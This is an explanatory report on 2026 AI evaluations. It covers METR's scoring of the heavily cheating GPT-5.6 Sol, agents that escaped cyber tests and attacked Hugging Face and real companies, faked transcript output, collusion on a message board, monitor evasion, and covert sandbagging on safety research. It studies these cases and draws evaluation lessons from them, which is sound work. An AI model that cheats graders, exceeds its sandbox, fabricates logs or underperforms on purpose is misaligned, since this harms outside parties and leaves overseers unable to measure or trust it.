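In CAISI's records, successful cheating was usually too rare to change a benchmark score much. In June 2026, METR tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that cheated so often that METR could not say with any confidence how capable it was. METR published three estimates from the same set of runs, the largest more than 20 times the smallest.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

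METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and people had timed only five of them.

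The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is 1/2. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If Heron had a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6, it would solve about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 30% of 40-hour tasks.

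METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the passes and failures. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

The method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not put a tight upper limit on its ability. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66.

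A few long tasks can therefore change the result substantially. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. It fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks in AI research engineering. The note's author suspected that the drop reflected noise from the small sample. Contamination could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

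The note also points out that no task in the set is longer than 30 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Three estimates from the same runs

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) reports that in one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

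To find such runs, METR usually has language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious ones. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores.

METR gave no percentage for GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate, but said it was higher than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate. For earlier models, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's study of models at four leading companies, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. That is well above CAISI's rates, though CAISI counted all runs and METR counted only successful ones on long tasks.

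| How cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks, and the upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

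### How should cheating count?

Suppose Heron makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 20 and fails 20 without cheating, and cheats on the other 60. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The testers want to know how many of the 60 Heron would have solved without cheating, but they can't work that out using any of these three rules.

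**Counting cheating as failure** is right if Heron cheats only when it is stuck. It's also reasonable for a customer who wants working software, because a program that passes its tests by cheating is no use to them. But a model may take a shortcut just because one is available, even on a task it could have solved properly, and counting that as a failure would understate the model's ability.

This is a particular problem in dangerous-capability tests. An undetected exploit tends to cause a false alarm, but if the testers detect it and mark it as a failure, it can lead to a false clearance. Under that scoring, the more a model cheats, the safer it looks. Sandbagging has the same effect, but a model that cheats need not be trying to look weak.

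A model that can hide an exploit in a submission to get at a hidden test has shown some skill in computer security, but METR gives it no credit for this under its standard rule.

The 11.3-hour estimate isn't guaranteed to be a minimum. If the reviewers missed some cheating, those runs still count as successes, and the estimate is too high. More successes on short tasks can also lower the horizon, although more successes on long tasks would normally raise it. In an experiment described in the March note, changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and became steeper.

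**Discarding the cheating runs** probably leaves a biased sample. Heron's 40 honest runs would be a fair sample if cheating had nothing to do with whether the model would otherwise have succeeded, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to. If Heron cheats mostly when it is about to fail, discarding those runs removes failures and makes the model look better than it is.

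Discarding also removed all the data from several of the long tasks that were most informative about GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper part of the curve depends most on those tasks, so losing their data helps explain why the interval became so wide.

**Counting cheating as success** measures whether the model can pass by any means. That may be worth knowing, but expressing the result in hours no longer means much. If people took 20 hours to write the software a task called for, a model that copies the answer from a hidden file still gets credit for 20 hours of work, though it has done a different and perhaps much shorter task. The 270-hour estimate is also nine times the length of the longest task in the set, so it comes from extending the curve far beyond the data.

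METR's standard rule seems the best of the three for comparing models that seldom cheat, because the choice of rule then makes little difference. For a model that cheats as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, it is better to repair the tasks and rerun them. METR had already changed or removed some tasks in January, partly because they were easy to exploit, but GPT-5.6 Sol still found weaknesses in the remaining tasks.

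### What a 40-hour limit would have decided

Suppose a developer releases a model only if its 50% time horizon is below a hypothetical limit of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass with the 11.3-hour estimate and fail with the 71-hour or 270-hour estimate. All three estimates come from the same runs, so the scoring rule alone decides whether the developer can release the model. This is true of any limit between 11.3 and 270 hours, although with a limit above 71 hours, the model would also pass if the testers discarded the cheating runs.

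Developers should therefore fix the scoring rule in advance, along with the limit. That would not have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, because METR had a standard rule, and a developer who applied it mechanically would have cleared the model based on a number that METR did not trust.

The developer could instead require the whole confidence interval to be below 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail if the testers discarded the cheating runs, and it would be borderline even under the standard rule, because that interval reaches 40 hours. A simpler protection would be to set a maximum cheating rate, above which the developer would void the test and keep the gate closed until somebody had a better measurement.

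A 40-hour limit would also be too high for this set of tasks, even with an honest model. No task is longer than 30 hours, so METR could only estimate by extrapolation whether a model had reached the limit.

### The evidence METR used instead

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

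In November 2025, seven months earlier, METR could use the time horizon more directly. It reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, to support its view that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

The other benchmark scores came from different tests, but they were only partly independent of the cheating problem. OpenAI supplied them, and METR didn't name the benchmarks or explain how OpenAI had treated cheating. In the blog post *Sol loves to cheat*, jumploops (2026) describes building an agent system that reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and then discovering that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. This is one person's experience with home-made software, but it shows that the cheating wasn't limited to METR's tasks.

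METR's conclusion could hold even if the model also cheated on OpenAI's tests. If OpenAI counted successful cheating as success, the model's scores were too high, and a model whose inflated scores are still ordinary probably isn't far ahead of its rivals. But if OpenAI counted cheating as failure, the scores could be too low, and so could METR's own standard estimate.

The trend does not depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in the tests, but only because it contains no information about that model. It shows what a typical new model could do, so it can't catch an atypical one, which is part of the purpose of a pre-release test.

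METR's judgement was still probably right, because full automation of AI research was a long way off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, placed the model below even the lower High threshold for AI self-improvement. Later evidence from ordinary work supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold. A corrupted measurement does less damage when the model is far below the limit, but the same fallback would be much weaker for a model close to it.

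METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review was about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

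### Later measurements

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was easy to see. OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour internally and told METR about it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Later OpenAI models seem to cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a testing company, found a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, the lowest of the models it tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Gray Swan's scenarios are not METR's tasks, so these rates don't show how much easier GPT-6.2 Astra would be to measure. The improvement may be real, but thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of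 its written reasoning in some tests, which is close to what worried METR.

METR has since relied less on a single horizon. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks aimed at AI research. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had already used the contest to measure the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports values between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The apparent gains from two of these models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR checked carefully. Testers can check whether a gain is real by repeating the faster training run.

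METR updated its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. That would put the model at about the hypothetical 40-hour limit.

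The update also includes tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were close to or just above METR's standard. A model has no automatic grader to exploit when people do the scoring, but it could still gain by persuading them that poor work is good.

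## Cyber evaluations in 2026 that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cyber evaluations in which their models had left the test environment and broken into the systems of unrelated companies. These runs were useless for measuring performance on the assigned tasks, but they were unusually good evidence of what the models could and would do when nothing stopped them.

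### The ExploitGym runs

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve secret data, called the flag. To estimate the upper limit of a model's cyber ability, OpenAI runs the benchmark without the filters on its public models and lets some agents work for far longer than customers' agents could.

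On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI intended them to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

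The message board alone was enough to spoil the measurement. ExploitGym is meant to measure what one agent can do on one task, but these agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks they reached milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Their results were also no longer independent of each other.

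OpenAI's grader had a separate fault. In the published version of ExploitGym, an agent passes only if it gets the flag by using the specified vulnerability, but OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out from public material how to produce the correct flag for any task, and METR concluded that they could have got perfect scores just by submitting those flags. But the agents expected the stricter grader they had read about, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that the internal version didn't have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the result as "no improvement on evaluation score".

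ExploitGym's developers also estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. If that holds for all 898 tasks, about 270 to 360 can't be solved as intended. But OpenAI found only 198 tasks (22%) for which no model had ever produced the correct flag. If the developers' estimate is roughly right, models must have found the flag some other way on about 70 to 160 tasks, and a grader that checks only the flag would have passed them. The estimate may simply be too high.

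The impossible tasks also helped cause the breach. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks kept searching because they could not finish, and the search led them outside the test.

#### Answers or the scorer?

On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents involved in the breach were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. Four weeks later, OpenAI still called attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident.

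METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly looking through records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. A stolen answer key would have been of little use to them, because they could already produce the flags and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible.

The two accounts overlap. OpenAI also found that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they expected the grader to check. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit to one early published account replaced a claim about answer keys with a weaker statement about apparent connections.

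How to repair the test depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for answers, the developer could write new tasks and keep the solutions private. If they were trying to fool the grader, that would do little, and it would help more to remove the impossible tasks or let agents report a broken task without losing marks.

METR's evidence is good but imperfect. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, far too many for people to read in the time available. It therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and warns that it can't rule out misleading analysis.

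In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had also replaced a command's real output with false output. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with what METR found in its copies of the transcripts. Testers usually rely on transcripts to decide whether a run was valid, so even a few false entries are a problem.

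#### The June warning

OpenAI could have noticed the fault before the July runs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were already using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the service they had been using and restarted its cyber evaluations three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

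The staff seem to have handled the June alert as a security question. But the scores from that run would have been doubtful even if the activity had posed no danger, because agents that share information are not taking the test their developer designed.

### The environments built by Irregular

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents across six runs. All three incidents involved environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cyber tests for AI developers.

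In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection at the time.

In the most serious incident, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

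Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found it in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in total.

Six of the 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are. A model can attack a real company only if it can reach one, so the useful figure would be the share of runs with an open connection that ended in an attack.

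Seven runs are probably too few to change Anthropic's overall scores, though four bad runs of a single test could change that test's score. In two of the incidents, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target. A model that fails a task for that reason looks less capable than it is, and a lower score on a dangerous-capability test favours release.

The delay in finding the January incident was a bigger problem. Anthropic regularly runs these evaluations before releasing a model, but it found the incident in August, six months after it published the system card for Opus 4.6 in February. It therefore made the release decision without evidence that might have mattered.

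#### One supplier, several developers

Irregular's work isn't limited to Anthropic. According to Dubach, OpenAI has also mentioned an incident involving Irregular, which it described as separate from the Hugging Face breach. (The UK's AISI reported another incident, in its own testing of Mythos 5.)

When several developers use the same supplier, one mistake can affect all of them. Suppose three developers each build their own test environment, and each has a 2% chance of accidentally leaving the network open. The chance that all three do so is 0.0008%. If all three use one supplier's environment instead, the chance is 2%.

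A shared fault is also harder to spot by comparing results. If no model can reach the simulated target, every developer's model will look weak, and the matching scores will seem to confirm each other. Pollanen's correlated tests have the same kind of dependence, but between the stages of one battery rather than between companies. With a shared supplier, though, a single repair can fix the problem for everyone, provided the first customer to notice it tells the others.

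It is also easier for neither side to take responsibility when two companies are involved. Anthropic concluded that either company could have caught the error by checking the network before the tests or reading the logs more thoroughly afterwards. Each may have assumed the other had done these checks.

### Was the test at fault, or the model?

If a model leaves a test environment only because the testers misled it, the run is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, and it repeatedly wrote that it was.

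Anthropic later changed its mind and concluded that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. Anthropic had restarted the model from points partway through the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual outputs from the run without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

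In July, Anthropic presented the internal research model's decision to stop attacking as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic restarted that run, the model usually kept attacking, so the original decision may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to the edits, attacking much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The conditions of OpenAI's test also encouraged bad behaviour. The agents had impossible tasks, a lot of time and messages from other agents urging them on, a combination OpenAI describes as rare and unexpected. METR agrees that the benchmark's design contributed. But OpenAI's agents broke ExploitGym's instruction to use only the specified vulnerability, while Anthropic's prompts set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag.

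Some agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

### How should a run that leaves the test count?

Imagine that Heron's developer adds a cyber test with 100 tasks and a stop-on-clear limit of 50%, so a lower score ends the cyber testing. Heron solves 44 tasks as intended and fails 46. On the other 10, it leaves the test environment and breaks into a real company.

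The developer could void the ten runs, since they don't measure Heron's ability at the tasks it was given. Heron would then score 44 out of 90, or 49%, and pass the gate. This keeps the score fair and comparable with other models' scores. But it would also end Heron's cyber testing just after the developer watched the model attack a real company, because the attack happened outside the test environment.

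It could instead count each of the ten runs as a failed safety test and hold the model back whatever its score. This rule is simple, and a company under pressure to release would find it hard to explain away. However, because one such run is enough to fail a model, a more careful developer that does more runs is far more likely to fail the same model. If a model leaves the test once in 20,000 runs on average, a developer that does 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of seeing it happen, while a developer that does 140,000 runs is almost certain to see it.

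Recording these incidents only as failures also loses information about capability. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and got through the defences of a large technology company, while Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Both would count as failures, but they suggest quite different levels of cyber ability.

Recording the runs under both headings avoids most of these problems. Heron's developer would void the ten scores, repair the environment and rerun those tasks. It would also keep the original runs as evidence about Heron's abilities and behaviour, and leave the gate closed until it had done both. If Heron solved seven of the ten tasks on the second attempt, it would score 51% and face further testing. If it solved two, it would score 46%, but the developer would still have to explain the break-ins before releasing it.

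Each of METR's rules for scoring cheating changes only the capability score. That single percentage can't represent both a model's ability and its willingness to break into a real company.

The drawback is that this takes time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks an investigation should answer, such as which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have done something worse in other conditions, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A developer should decide in advance to keep the gate closed during the investigation, because a commercial deadline will make it tempting to open it.

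Someone also has to determine which runs reached real systems, and the model's own account is not a safe basis for that. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A record of which outside systems the model contacted would be harder to dispute.

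### What the developers did

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs, blocked new ones and removed the benchmark from its list of evaluations. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family except for one version, which it found and shut down six days later. It did not automatically allow lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart. The wider pause in training and the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework came in August.

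OpenAI then built a new evaluation based on this failure, which measures how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. In early experiments, the rate of such compromises fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products. This is encouraging for customers but less relevant to capability tests, where OpenAI had been using much lighter instructions and had deliberately switched off other safeguards.

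OpenAI reused the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a capability test, in the alignment test with tempting targets that helped to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra. This is close to recording the runs as both capability and alignment results. OpenAI also began expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It first attributed the incidents mostly to the test environment, which came close to treating the runs as invalid. In its later assessment, it treated the runs as evidence of misalignment and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of a problem this severe. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has agreed to an independent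 investigation by METR.

Anthropic also added tests to its pre-release battery, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for a real network.

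## Alignment tests that models recognise as tests

Anthropic was cautious about its simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. On a real network, the newer Claude models might have stopped or, like Mythos 5, convinced themselves that the network was fake and carried on.

Late alignment tests are especially vulnerable to this problem. A model that recognises a virology exam still has to know virology to pass, but in an alignment test its choices can change if it thinks somebody is watching. The scenarios are also artificial, and any invented part can look staged. To find out whether Heron would switch off a monitor, its developer has to invent an office with a monitor in it, a reason to switch it off, and the replies of every program Heron uses.

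OpenAI reported in December 2026 that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool replies, made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to test one behaviour. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look fake to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

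### Noticing a test, behaving differently and sandbagging

Suppose Heron writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning during 40 of 100 office tasks. Its developer then knows that Heron recognised at least 40 of the tasks as tests, but not whether this changed its behaviour. To find out, the developer would have to run the same tasks with and without the clues that suggest a test and compare the results. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove sandbagging, because Heron might have behaved better than usual, or tried to do what it thought the testers wanted and guessed wrong.

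*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They measured "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about whether a monitor will catch it without deciding whether it is in a test.

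In one of their tests, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain limit would block its deployment. The released version of o3 metagamed, meaning it reasoned about oversight, in 54.5% of samples, and took the misaligned action of deliberately underperforming in 10.8%. So in at least 43.7% of samples, it metagamed but didn't deliberately underperform.

The researchers also reversed the rule, so that a score *below* the limit would block deployment. During o3's training, reasoning about the evaluation became much more common under the original rule but not under the reversed one. Both versions told the model that it was being evaluated, so knowing this can't explain the difference. The model probably reasoned about the evaluation more when it could gain from a low score. The rate of evaluation awareness therefore depends on both the model and the test, and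 may not carry over to another test.

OpenAI found that, in some cases, remarks by o3 such as "This looks like a test of alignment" had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved. These remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests during a stage of training that contained no alignment exercises. But in many of the tests, misbehaviour stayed high or increased even though metagaming was common.

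A model can also underperform for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on the model. While using Astra for safety research, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then wrote matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work.

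Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Consistent with this, the gap grew by half when the instructions told Astra to be careful. In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. A tester who saw only the 10% figure would have had little reason to doubt it.

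### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed such a method at OpenAI and describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take a user's conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automatic grader counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs across many such conversations, which gives a forecast of how often it will occur after release. When the model is released, the same grader runs on real conversations to check the forecast.

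The researchers tested Deployment Simulation on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method included an update made after the model's release.

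The simplest question for a release decision is whether a problem will become more or less common. For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for OpenAI's standard "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The counts come from an earlier version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from June 2026.

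The gap is therefore five predictions. The comparison also does not cover deception or other misaligned actions, because the Challenging Prompts tests include only disallowed content. When Williams and colleagues included every category with a large enough change, the simulation was right 84% of the time, but there was no standard test to compare it with.

#### How accurate were the forecasts?

The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is useful for telling a rare problem from a common one but rough if a gate depends on a precise limit. Over all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, contrary to one of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The simulation did better on large changes, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

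The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer that relied on the forecast and set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have cleared a model that was well over the limit.

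They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But this is limited evidence that the method would catch the next new problem, because it was one fairly common behaviour and they found it in old data.

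#### How often GPT-5.2 recognised a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a whole transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. In the other two, a monitor read the model's reasoning from the original run. One measure looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for metagaming in general.

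| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

On each measure, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. That puts the simulated rate on the first measure between about 2% and 14%, far below the rate for standard tests, which GPT-5.2 almost always identified as tests.

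The figure of almost 100% shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise standard tests when asked, but it does not show that the model was thinking about being tested while it took them. The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the transcripts came from a mathematics exam and a public coding benchmark, where recognition is unsurprising and probably does little harm. The second and third measures are more relevant to an alignment test, but they can only count thoughts that the model writes down.

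The simulation also leaves out much real use. The main study excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. A sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Since users wrote their messages to an older model, they may not have asked for things that only the new one can do.

Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. One public source is WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data. That may be accurate enough for an independent group to check whether a developer's forecast is roughly right.

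#### Simulating agents

Deployment Simulation is harder for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The developer usually can't recreate all of these as they were at the time. It also can't let an unreleased model act on the live systems, since the model might cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. They tested this on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent, Codex. A judge, also a language model, saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material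 and 49.5% with all of it, where random guessing would give 50%.

The improvement is impressive, but the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect what GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI warned in December that inconsistent tool replies can still reveal a simulation, even when the task comes from real use. The original session also helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, because there are then no recorded replies to copy. The simulation is therefore likely to be least realistic for new behaviour, which a late-stage test most needs to catch.

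Long tasks are another difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. The pre-deployment tests could have missed these failures even if the model had never suspected it was being tested, because they did not cover the relevant situations.

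### Models that behaved better outside the test

A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 found that, for one kind of behaviour, models behaved worse when they knew they were in a test. Many people assume the opposite, which would mean that alignment tests tend to cause false clearances.

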